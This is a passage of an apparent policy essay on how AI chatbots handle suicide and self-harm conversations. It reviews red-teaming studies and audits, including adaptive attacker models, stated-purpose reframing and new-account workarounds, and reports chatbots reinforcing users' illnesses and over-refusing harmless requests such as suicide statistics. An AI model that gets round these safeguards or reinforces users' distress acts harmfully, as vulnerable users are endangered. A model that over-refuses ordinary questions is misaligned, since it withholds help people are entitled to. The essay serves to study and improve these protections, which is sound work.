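In October 2025 OpenAI published results from self-harm conversations of up to 40 turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. According to Morrin and colleagues, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew, while the October version stayed fairly steady. This is progress, but they also say Adam Raine sent more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A model whose replies stay steady for 40 turns may still give worse ones over months of conversation.

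### Supportive replies that feed an illness

A conversation can also become dangerous even if no single reply breaks a rule. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They used a system called SIM-VAIL, in which one AI model plays a vulnerable user, a chatbot replies, and another AI model scores each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

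Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, or a strong fear of abandonment. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with them or becoming emotionally dependent on it. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

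Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score at 1.02, where lower is better, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Scores rose as conversations went on, steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression, though in some conversations they fell again.

The risk was highest when a normally supportive chatbot habit reinforced the user's particular illness. The preliminary version of *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026) gives the example of a depressed user who expresses hopelessness. In replies that might each look kind by themselves, the chatbot treats the user's withdrawal from others as understandable, and the user feels understood but withdraws further.

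A refusal can't prevent this, because the user hasn't asked for anything forbidden. The researchers told their simulated users never to request step-by-step instructions for self-harm, so SIM-VAIL provides little evidence about how well a chatbot withholds dangerous information.

They also tried to repair conversations by replacing the first reply that scored at least 7 with a safer one and letting the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning than in an unrepaired copy, and the difference lasted for at least five turns. But it was small, between 0.4 and 0.7 points on the ten-point scale, according to the study's *Peer Review File*. The simulated user had instructions to keep pushing, so a real person who felt calmer after a better reply might have benefited more.

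### Signs of danger that arrive separately

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether chatbots connect signs of trouble that a user mentions at different points, such as sleeping badly and, ten messages later, no longer going to class. Its nine scenarios, written with three community mental health support workers, involved depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user got help with everyday tasks over 21 turns and gave five signs of trouble, either all in one message or spread through the conversation. The support workers decided what a good reply would do, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

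When the five signs came together, four of the six models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) met that standard in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the same information was spread out, they met it in only 3% to 6%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 68–97% to 59–87%.

Separate chats should make the problem worse, since a model can't connect signs of danger it never receives. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues gave three chatbots the same user messages in different arrangements. The chatbots intervened appropriately 87.5% of the time when the messages came in a single prompt, 50% when they came as a five-turn conversation, and 41.7% when each came separately. OpenAI's safety summaries should help by carrying earlier signs into a new chat. Peart and colleagues kept each test within one chat, so their results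 don't measure how much the summaries help.

People also miss scattered warning signs. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, although many had known risk factors such as earlier self-harm.

### What the companies' own tests report

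Company results look much better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* compares the ChatGPT model of August 15, 2025 with the version that replaced it on October 3. In the test for self-harm intent, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, so failures fell by almost half. In a test covering delusions, psychosis and mania, that share rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

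OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. It also created the test on delusions, psychosis and mania for the same launch as the improved model. That makes the large gain less surprising, because a company can be expected to do well on a test of what it has just been working on.

The two kinds of test also use different standards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, AI models graded the company's replies mainly by checking for content that its policies forbid. A reply that helps with dinner and ignores five signs of depression may contain nothing forbidden, but it would fail the support workers' standard.

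Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Morrin and colleagues note that Anthropic's multi-turn results are overall figures, so they don't show whether replies got worse toward the end of a conversation.

More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. This is close to the weakness that Peart and colleagues measured. Their study included only one OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, so repeating it on GPT-6 Astra would be a good check.

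### Classifiers that miss danger

A classifier can fail by scoring a dangerous message too low, as OpenAI admitted its own did. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for such misses in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health support app. Ash has two separate protections. Its conversational model is trained to recognize risk and suggest a crisis line, while a classifier checks the user's messages without access to the model's replies. If the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

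An AI judge flagged 800 of the conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 as real cases, so the classifier missed at least 15% of the real cases among the 800.

In 77 of those 80 cases, the model offered crisis resources anyway. The three failures involved self-injury rather than suicidal thoughts, and two of the three users received crisis resources in another session. In one conversation that the classifier missed, the user's later messages made sense only in light of earlier ones, and the model interpreted them correctly.

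Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38% (3 of 800), but the 800 include flagged conversations with no real risk and others in which the classifier had already acted. Clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations and found six with suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the model had offered crisis resources in all six. This is encouraging, but six conversations are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 46%.

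Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The study counts a crisis referral as success, whatever else the reply contained. People who choose a mental health app probably have less reason to hide their distress from it, so these results may not apply to users who are trying to avoid detection.

### A stated purpose that outweighs the warning signs

A model can't check the reason someone gives for asking a dangerous question. Harmless reasons are usually true, and developers want nurses and novelists to get answers. But a harmless purpose stated in the latest message may outweigh signs of danger from an hour earlier.

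Stamatis and colleagues gave several models ten published prompts about suicide and self-harm, 100 times each, and then added a harmless-sounding purpose to the prompts. Harmful replies rose from 13% to 58% for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1, but fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. For Ash's model, which the researchers tested without its classifier, the rate rose from 0.4% to 10%. A stated purpose therefore often makes harmful replies more likely. The test didn't include a long history of distress, so it can't show how a model would respond to a stated purpose after months of warning signs.

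On another published test, which reframes dangerous requests over several turns, every model gave safe answers nearly every time. These results only partly show how the models would respond to a real user, who can change approach after each refusal. Morrin and colleagues also warn that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful once developers train their models on it.

### An attacker that adapts

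In *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University, used an AI model as an adaptive attacker. The model pursued ten harmful goals in English and French, with up to 20 turns per attempt. The goals covered six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill, including encouraging children to harm themselves. A second AI model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied.

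Of 420 attempts, 145 (about 35%) succeeded. Where possible, the researchers tested both the public app and the API, the connection outside developers use, which usually has fewer added protections.

| Chatbot | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |

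Steel and colleagues conclude that the layers a company adds to its app can close gaps left by the model. Meta AI is their best example, because its classifier blocked 87% of attempts outright. But it tended to block the harmless opening message rather than the later, more dangerous ones, so it probably stops many ordinary users as well. Without an API to test, nobody outside Meta can tell how the model would have done alone.

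ChatGPT's app did better than its API, but the app mostly ran a different model, so the added layers may not be the reason. Gemini's app was no safer than its API. The audit shows that a complete product can resist this kind of attack, but not how much each layer contributes.

Chatbot protections worked better for self-harm than for most topics. About 19% of attempts to bypass the self-harm protections succeeded, calculated from the audit's figures. No attempt succeeded against Claude or Meta AI, but Gemini's app provided dangerous detail in two of six attempts at one goal.

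The chatbots gave crisis referrals in 49 of the 84 self-harm conversations, but in three of those they also produced the harmful content. Most referrals came within the first four turns. A chatbot that hadn't suggested help by then rarely did so later, even as the requests became more dangerous.

Trying again often changed the outcome. In 27% of the test conditions, at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed. The attacker worded its messages differently each time, which explains some of the variation, but a persistent person would do that too.

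Updates can also strengthen some protections while weakening others. Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, and successful self-harm attacks through the API fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12. Successful attempts to get bullying messages aimed at a child rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The overall rate barely changed, so a company that checked only that rate would have missed both changes.

### Conditions other than suicide

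Lawsuits and news coverage have concentrated on suicide, and chatbot safeguards seem to have improved mainly there. Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University tested eight chatbots on 16 conditions, including eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder. According to Northeastern's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, most models withstood repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm, where the same researchers had earlier found serious gaps.

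Other conditions had much weaker protection. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81%. Because the three rates are identical, they may be the share of conditions each model failed on (13 of 16) rather than the share of conversations. Every model was more likely to fail when the user's intent was hidden. Some models were stricter about insomnia or gambling than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which Canca called "obviously much more dangerous".

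Claude did best, and Grok matched Claude's Sonnet model, although Grok 4 had come last in SIM-VAIL. The Grok versions may have differed, but a chatbot can evidently be good at refusing and bad at detecting when its support is doing harm. A single ranking of "safe" chatbots would therefore be misleading.

Safeguards organized by topic work poorly because people's problems can overlap. Someone with an eating disorder or an addiction may also be suicidal, and a model that is careful about only one of these can still endanger them.

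### Going around the layers

Parental alerts and Trusted Contact fail most simply when the user never enrolls. Steel and colleagues observe that most other protections are optional for companies, since each company decides which ones to switch on and usually doesn't disclose its choices.

Age checks have a similar gap. All four companies in the audit relied on a birthdate or a checkbox at sign-up, without verifying age. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then looked for signs that a user might be a minor, but their disclosures give no error rates for these estimates, so outsiders can't tell how many teenagers get adult settings. Common Sense Media's test accounts stayed on adult settings after the testers said they were 13, which suggests that the number may not be small.

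A second account starts without the history, linked parent or trusted contact of the first. Steel and colleagues used fresh accounts, so their results are a rough guide to how chatbots will respond to a new account. Companies can ban extra accounts, but first they have to recognize that they belong to the same person. None of these studies measured how often vulnerable users open a second account.

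Finally, a user can move to another service, which could make a large difference given the gap between 5% and 67% in the public apps. Small apps built on a company's API may have even less protection, since they don't automatically get the layers in the company's own app. The audit didn't test such apps.

Suppose 60% of refused users try another chatbot, and its safeguards fail in a third of attempts to get harmful answers about self-harm, as the newer Gemini model's did. If those answers are as dangerous as the ones the first chatbot refused to give, switching cancels about 20% of the refusals' benefit. If the second chatbot's safeguards failed as often as the older Gemini model's, switching would cancel half. So when one company makes its chatbot safer, its competitors' refusals also become more useful.

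### Failures with a shared cause

A model, a classifier and a human reviewer may all see the same conversation, and a believable false purpose can mislead all three.

Training, testing and filtering may also share gaps in the examples used to develop them. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that all three are likely to work worst on language unlike those examples. People with some mental health conditions communicate in unusual ways, while tests before release often use short, standard conversations and filters look mostly for obvious danger. The model might therefore misread an unusual expression of distress, the tests might not reveal this weakness, and the filter might miss the distress too.

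Ash provides a rare measurement of how much the two layers' failures overlap. Its model failed in only three of the 80 cases that the classifier missed, or about 4%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%, far below the 100% expected if both layers always missed the same cases. The low overlap may be partly because the developers trained the model on psychotherapy data and the classifier on real use of the app. The study doesn't report how often the model failed when the classifier succeeded, so it can't show whether their failures are fully independent. Someone deliberately avoiding detection might also find more of the cases that both miss.

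A chatbot model and a classifier that checks one message at a time can offset some of each other's weaknesses. The classifier can't drift during a long conversation as the model can. But it also can't connect warning signs scattered across messages, which the model can do, at least in principle.

Opening a new account is probably the clearest common cause of failure, because it removes the history, the contact and the parental link at once. Better training of the model or the classifier would not restore them.

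### What simulated users and AI judges can show

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot fails by having people in a suicidal crisis use it. Simulated users let them give many chatbots the same test. The Canadian audit cost about $42 in fees for outside AI services, plus the researchers' own computing, so companies and regulators could easily afford to repeat such tests after every update.

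AI judges don't agree very well with clinicians, though they do so about as well as clinicians agree with each other. In SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians rated samples of the conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.49 between the AI judge and a clinician, 0.41 between two clinicians, and 0.91 between two AI judges. The last figure is for whole conversations rather than single replies, so the comparison is rough, but AI judges may share assumptions that clinicians don't. If so, adding a second AI judge may do little to correct the first.

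The choice of judge can also affect the scores. When the researchers used GPT-5 instead of Claude models to play the user and judge the replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still better than any other chatbot's score in the original test.

The clinicians found 80% of the simulated messages plausible or genuine and only 1% clearly artificial. But the University of Oxford, which helped lead the study, warns against reading the results as estimates of how often harm occurs in ordinary use, since SIM-VAIL puts chatbots under deliberate pressure. The study also tested models through their APIs, so it left out account history, human reviewers and other parts of the finished products.

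The biggest gap is that tests with simulated users can't show how many people a refusal would stop or what those people would do next. A simulated user keeps pushing because its instructions require it, and it can't get tired, call a friend or change its mind. Morrin and colleagues add that a transcript doesn't reliably reveal someone's mental state, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They propose asking patients to donate their chatbot conversations and linking these, with consent, to health records. Researchers could then compare what a chatbot wrote with what happened to the person afterward.

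## How a chatbot should respond to attempts to get around it

A chatbot that has refused a dangerous request should refuse again when the user retries. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's log, told Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, that chatbots must block information about suicide methods every time. Few people would dispute that, but people disagree about what else the chatbot should do, such as whether it should keep talking, how long it should remember what the user disclosed, and when it should tell somebody.

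### Ending the chat

Each further message is another chance for the safeguards to fail, and they tend to weaken in long conversations. Ending the chat stops both problems, at least in that chat. It might also push the person back toward friends and family, as Laura Reiley believes would have happened with her daughter.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals gave refusals an average rating of 4.07 and users gave them 3.64. The sample is too small to conclude much from that difference. Both groups thought refusals did more good in the long term than in the first few hours. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right.

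One professional said that deferring to human professionals is safest because nobody knows how a user will interpret an AI's reply. But another thought that giving someone only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", and a third expected a depressed person to conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that cutting off someone in crisis may itself cause harm.

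Ending a chat also prevents very little. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that when Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately start another or continue by editing an earlier message. That may be enough to deal with abusive users, who are the reason for the feature. But if a suicidal user starts again, the chatbot may no longer have the context that led it to refuse. Locking the account would be a stronger barrier, but the person can go elsewhere. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after being refused.

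If the company is worried that a long conversation has made the model less careful, it could pass the conversation to a fresh copy of the model with a summary of the danger. This would be better than making the person leave.

### Refusing and continuing to talk

The case for staying in the conversation is that a person who is still talking can still change their mind. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Afterward, 60% took a step that crisis research supports: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep.

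None of them called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated because the chatbot did little else. Recommending a helpline also doesn't address some of the reasons respondents had turned to AI. A third did so partly because they feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter partly because they didn't want to be a burden.

This survey is weak evidence that chatbots help. The respondents came through a mental health charity, most were satisfied with the chatbot, and only four described active suicidal thoughts. The survey also couldn't include people who had died, and some respondents might have called a therapist without the chatbot. But it suggests that people in distress will often accept some kind of help while ignoring the kind that chatbots recommend most.

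The main objection to the chatbot staying in the conversation is that it may replace the people it should be leading the user to. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. The user never asked for dangerous information, so the study tested how chatbots handle reluctance to seek help, not attempts to get around safeguards.

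Every chatbot suggested outside help at first, but they differed in how long they kept suggesting it after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner. Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

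However, how often a chatbot repeats its suggestion to get help is a poor measure of care on its own. The Claude models rarely repeated the suggestion but asked about the user's safety in almost every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the suggestion, but once the subject changed, it asked about safety in fewer than 1% of its replies. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from doing so.

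The most useful question a chatbot can ask may be what stops the user from accepting help. Programs that train ordinary people in suicide prevention teach them to ask a person directly about suicide, persuade that person to accept help and connect them with it. Nepal and colleagues note that this kind of persuasion depends on finding out what stands in the way. In the NPR story that Michigan Public published, Whiteside similarly said Rottenberg's chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist.

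Ajmani and colleagues interviewed experts who suggested small steps, such as naming someone who could be there tomorrow or practicing what to say to them. One of the professionals in Tang's study would ask which of two crisis services the person would rather use, because choosing is itself a step. Nobody has tested whether any of these approaches makes chatbot users more likely to get help. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that companies add to their apps, so the apps may already do better.

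### Giving a safe partial answer

Most people who ask about suicide are not trying to die. A novelist may be writing about it, a clinician may need to recognize an overdose, and a researcher may want figures. Chatbots have sometimes treated them all as dangerous. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 RAND Corporation study in which Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year. ChatGPT would not name good online resources for people with suicidal thoughts, even though withholding them protects nobody.

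A partial answer that leaves out only the dangerous details gives these people most of what they need. The novelist can get help with what a character feels and how the family copes afterward. The clinician can learn which symptoms need emergency treatment, and the researcher can get the statistics. A few professionals need the missing details, but they usually have reference works and colleagues to consult.

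However, someone who gets partial answers across twenty replies, each harmless on its own, might piece together information the chatbot would have refused to give all at once. The system therefore has to judge each answer together with the ones before it, but chatbots are still bad at connecting things a user mentions at different times.

Partial answers can also be hard to recognize as refusals. One woman told Tang and colleagues that softer refusals seemed gentle at first but became "camouflage", because she couldn't tell when a rule had been triggered. She had felt ashamed when a chatbot flatly refused her, but she came to prefer flat refusals because she at least knew what was happening. The chatbot should probably say plainly that it is leaving something out because of its own limits, without suggesting that the user did something wrong.

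The same woman liked how Replika, a companion app, refused by saying it was still learning to discuss a topic. That is kinder, but misleading if the company has decided never to answer, and it may encourage the user to try again later.

### Slowing the request down

Slowing users down is useful because a suicidal crisis may pass during the delay, which is also why barriers on bridges help. A chatbot could ask a question before answering, wait before discussing certain subjects again, or require the user to sign in.

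Users in Tang's study liked the idea of the chatbot asking them a question, because they often felt it had misunderstood them. One mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. But if people can get dangerous details by stating the right purpose, asking for their purpose only teaches them to invent one. Their answer should affect how the chatbot helps, but never whether it releases those details.

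A clinician in the study described asking whether the person has a plan, could carry it out and has tried before, and becoming more concerned with each yes. These questions slow the conversation down and produce information that a refusal doesn't.

Another proposal was a "listening mode", in which the person can keep writing while the chatbot steps back from its usual role. This would delay someone without rejecting them, and it might suit quite a few people, since 44% of respondents in Ajmani's survey had used the chatbot mainly to vent.

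Friction, such as making users answer questions before they get a response, affects everyone who asks, and they can switch to another chatbot in seconds. A company should use it only for requests for dangerous details, and never for anything that leads to help, such as a request for a crisis line.

### Restrictions that last after a disclosure

Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions* describes an early test by Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca in which several chatbots refused a user who disclosed suicidal intent, then complied when the user gave a different purpose. Schoene points out that both statements came in the same conversation, so the link between them should have been clear. By comparison, she says, nobody could tell a doctor the same thing and leave the office without at least resources and a follow-up appointment.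 Canca adds that even delaying the information is worthwhile, because suicide can be impulsive.

Their argument implies that a protection triggered when a user discloses their intent should be hard to undo. If the user can switch it off with a sentence, it lasts only as long as the user wants. The chatbot can't verify the user's new stated purpose, but it already has strong evidence of the original one. People do sometimes say things they don't mean, but wrongly withholding a few details from them for a while does much less harm than wrongly releasing them.

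The objection to lasting restrictions is that people learn from them not to disclose suicidal thoughts. A professional in Tang's study said that when she has to report a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and tells her they won't confide in her again. She can usually try to repair the relationship, but she doubts an AI could. Saltz and Leibowicz write that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) quotes a woman who lost her partner to suicide and credits ChatGPT with saving her life. She valued being able to say openly that she was suicidal without anyone calling the police.

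Many people at risk of suicide already conceal it. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a review in which about half of those who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the week or month before their death. A safeguard that relies on users disclosing suicidal intent will miss such people, and it will miss more of them if it penalizes users for disclosing.

These are good reasons to worry, but they mostly concern the police, hospitals and broken confidences. Losing access to a few kinds of answer is a much milder consequence. A company can also withhold dangerous details from everybody from the start, so that a user who mentions suicidal thoughts loses very little by being honest. After the disclosure, the chatbot would be more attentive, and more careful with innocent-looking questions that could contribute to an attempt, but it would still help with recipes, cover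 letters and grief.

It is harder to say how long this should last. Once a risk is confirmed, the mental health app Ash monitors its chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends, according to Stamatis and colleagues. Five turns can pass in a few minutes, but a permanent restriction would still apply years after someone recovered. Among young people who harm themselves again within a year of a hospital visit, about half do so in the first month, so a month is a reasonable first guess for a chatbot. New signs of danger would restart the month. Hospital patients differ from chatbot users, so companies should test this guess.

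Restricting a user for a month also means keeping a record of something very private for that long. The company could store a marker with an expiry date instead of the conversation itself, keep the marker away from advertising and ordinary staff, and tell the user that it exists. Telling users would make it easier for them to evade the restriction with a second account, but hiding the marker would be worse, because people would find out eventually and trust the chatbot less.

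### Most flags are false

A company that wants to do more than refuse has to identify which users are at risk, which is hard to do accurately. In the earlier example of a million users, the detector caught 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk but also flagged 9,985 others, so only 12% of the people it flagged were at risk. At the same rates, a detector for a chatbot with a billion weekly users would wrongly flag about ten million people a week.

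Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the company does next. Suppose an action does *B* good for a person at risk and *C* harm to a person who isn't, and *p* is the chance that a flagged person is at risk. On average, the action does more good than harm if *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently, if *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a gentle question and a crisis line number help a person at risk 20 times as much as they bother someone who isn't, the threshold for offering them is 1/21, or about 5%, well below a 12% signal. If a mistaken alert to a relative does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%. If a mistaken police visit does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, it is 75%. These ratios are invented, and reasonable people would choose different ones, but they would probably still put the three actions in the same order.

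A second check can make the signal more reliable. Ash uses a first model designed to miss very little and a slower second model that checks what the first has flagged. In the table below, the second check confirms 80% of the real cases that reach it.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk | At-risk people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| Second check wrongly confirms 5% of false flags | 1,080 | 499 | 68% | 420 |
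| Second check wrongly confirms 20% of false flags | 1,080 | 1,997 | 35% | 420 |

The last row shows what might happen if the two checks tend to misread the same people. Even in the better case, nearly a third of the people flagged by both checks are not at risk, and the system misses 420 people at risk instead of 150. The first flag is enough to justify a kind question, so the company shouldn't wait for the second check before asking one. The 270 people at risk whom the second check drops would then still be asked.

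Most people at risk of suicide are also not about to die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If that rate applied to the 1,080 people in the table, about 40 would die by suicide in that time. The others may be suffering badly and deserve help, but for most of them, a stranger coming to the door would not prevent a death.

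### Repeated attempts as a warning sign

A company can learn about a user from their attempts to get around a refusal. A person who asks once may be curious, but it is more worrying when someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts is refused and comes back on three different nights.

How much persistence after a refusal changes the likelihood that a flagged user is at risk depends on who else persists. Among flagged users, there is about one person at risk for every 7.4 who are not. If those at risk are five times as likely as the others to persist, the ratio among people who persist is five to 7.4, and the share at risk rises from 12% to 40%. If they are only twice as likely, it rises to 21%. If novelists, testers and annoyed nurses persist twice as often as people in crisis, the share falls to about 6%, and persistence becomes weak evidence that a user is not at risk.

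Nobody has published the real ratio. A company could estimate it by having clinicians review, under strict privacy rules, a random sample of conversations from users who persisted and users who didn't. The company should look at different kinds of persistence separately, since a professional might try again once with more detail, while someone in crisis might return at three in the morning.

Until someone has measured whether repeated attempts to get around a chatbot mean that the danger is rising, they are a reason to pay closer attention and perhaps to involve a reviewer, but they don't justify calling anyone. They are also a bad reason to ban the account, because if they do mean that, a ban would remove the person just as the evidence became strong.

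### Bringing in a person

Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins wants anyone who intends to die by suicide to reach a human who can assess the risk and get them into care. Some evidence suggests that how the person is referred matters. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on teenagers with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider introduces the patient directly to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. Whiteside suggests that a chatbot offer to connect the person to 988 and keep sharing ways to calm down while they are on the line. She also thinks chatbot companies should help pay for crisis services, which would have to answer the additional calls.

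If the connection needs the user's agreement, a weak signal is enough, because a mistaken offer is easy to decline. Bringing a trained person into the chat requires more care because someone has to read a private conversation, though the user can see who has joined and can leave.

Contacting a third party is much riskier. In Ajmani's survey, 40% of the crises began with a distressing event in a relationship. One woman turned to AI because she was having problems with her boyfriend, who was her only support. Another respondent was distressed about being LGBTQ+, had not come out to family or friends, and lived in a place where coming out was dangerous. A company that picked the nearest relative from an address book could easily have made either situation worse.

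Letting people choose their own contact in advance, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact does, avoids most of this. But Wilcox told NPR that if the chosen person doesn't accept the invitation, the rejection could add to the user's distress.

Police visits are the hardest case. A user in Tang's study avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared a welfare check. When the service checked her location during an earlier call, she felt it invaded her privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can be especially fraught for minorities who face more violence from the police. Whiteside and other suicide prevention specialists have asked chatbot companies to avoid responses that resemble policing or detention. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to law enforcement.

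The best argument for overriding a suicidal user's privacy is that privacy matters little to someone who dies, and people who survive an attempt are often glad that somebody intervened. Therapists break confidentiality for this reason when they believe a patient is about to attempt suicide. But a therapist has usually met the patient, can ask more questions, and can call the next day to repair the damage. A chatbot company has only text from a stranger, and often doesn't reliably know where that person is.

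A company could reasonably make an exception when someone describes an attempt already under way. The chance that the danger is real may then exceed even the 75% threshold, and waiting for a friend to read a message could be fatal. The chatbot should first urge the person to call emergency services, and the company should have a lawful way to make the call itself if the person can't.

The company should tell users its policy, whatever it is, before they confide anything. One professional in Tang's study tells all her patients at the start that she must act to keep them safe if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves. Some patients presumably hold back as a result. But those who speak have agreed to the terms, and adults who want to discuss suicidal thoughts in private can find out whether they can do so there.

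### One conversation

This fictional example shows how these choices might fit together. Nora, a 31-year-old translator, uses a chatbot that combines layers from several real products with some of the proposals above. Last spring she named her brother Tom as her trusted contact.

A chatbot helps Nora with an email to a client, and she then mentions that she doesn't see the point of waking up tomorrow. The chatbot asks directly whether she is thinking about suicide. She says she is and asks for information that could help her attempt it. The chatbot tells her that it doesn't give anyone that information but would like to keep talking. It asks what has put her off calling a crisis line. She is afraid that someone will send the police, so the chatbot explains what is known about when that happens and offers other ways to reach a person.

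Twenty minutes later she gives a professional reason for her question, and the chatbot still declines. On Tuesday she opens a new chat and asks something that would look harmless on its own. The chatbot gives a careful, partial answer and asks how she has been since last night. After she tries twice more, the chatbot tells her that a reviewer may look at the conversation and that it may notify Tom, and it offers to help her write to him first. She doesn't reply. A reviewer reads the conversation and sends the alert.

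| What happens | Layer that acts | Cost if it is wrong | What still protects Nora if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sounds hopeless | Model training and the first detector | An awkward question for someone who is just tired | Checks on her later messages |
| She asks for dangerous information | Refusal | A novelist has to do without one detail | The classifier that checks the reply |
| She gives a new purpose | Restriction after disclosure | A real professional has to look elsewhere | The same classifier, which ignores the stated purpose |
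| She opens a new chat | Safety summary from Monday | A cautious answer to an ordinary question | The refusal, if she asks for anything openly dangerous |
| She keeps trying | Second detector, then a reviewer | A stranger reads a private conversation | Refusals stay in place, and the crisis line stays on the screen |
| The reviewer is worried | Alert to Tom | Embarrassment, perhaps a quarrel, and less honesty next time | The chatbot keeps talking, and the restriction lasts into the following weeks |

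Tom might be asleep, so the chatbot doesn't stop when the alert goes out. It asks Nora whether anyone else could be with her tonight and whether she would like to be connected to a counselor now.

The weakest point is Tuesday's new chat. If Nora had opened it in a second account, she would have seemed to be asking for the first time, and only the model's own caution, the detector and the reply classifier would have been left.

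## Foreseeable misuse and who is responsible

If a user like Nora gets past every layer of safeguards and comes to harm, a court may have to decide whether the company should have expected it. OpenAI calls Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT unforeseeable, while his parents say the company had every reason to expect it.

### What a maker should expect

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which gives safety guidance to people who write international standards, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behavior. According to a note, this covers all types of users, including children.

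Chair makers intend people to sit on their chairs. They can easily predict that people will also stand on them to reach a shelf, so a chair that tips over under a standing adult may be badly designed. Riding a chair down a ski slope is unforeseeable abuse, and no standard requires the maker to prepare for it.

A use can be foreseeable even if the maker disapproves of it. Under ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, designers should expect people to take the path of least resistance. By that test, workers who bypass a guard because it slows them down are behaving predictably.

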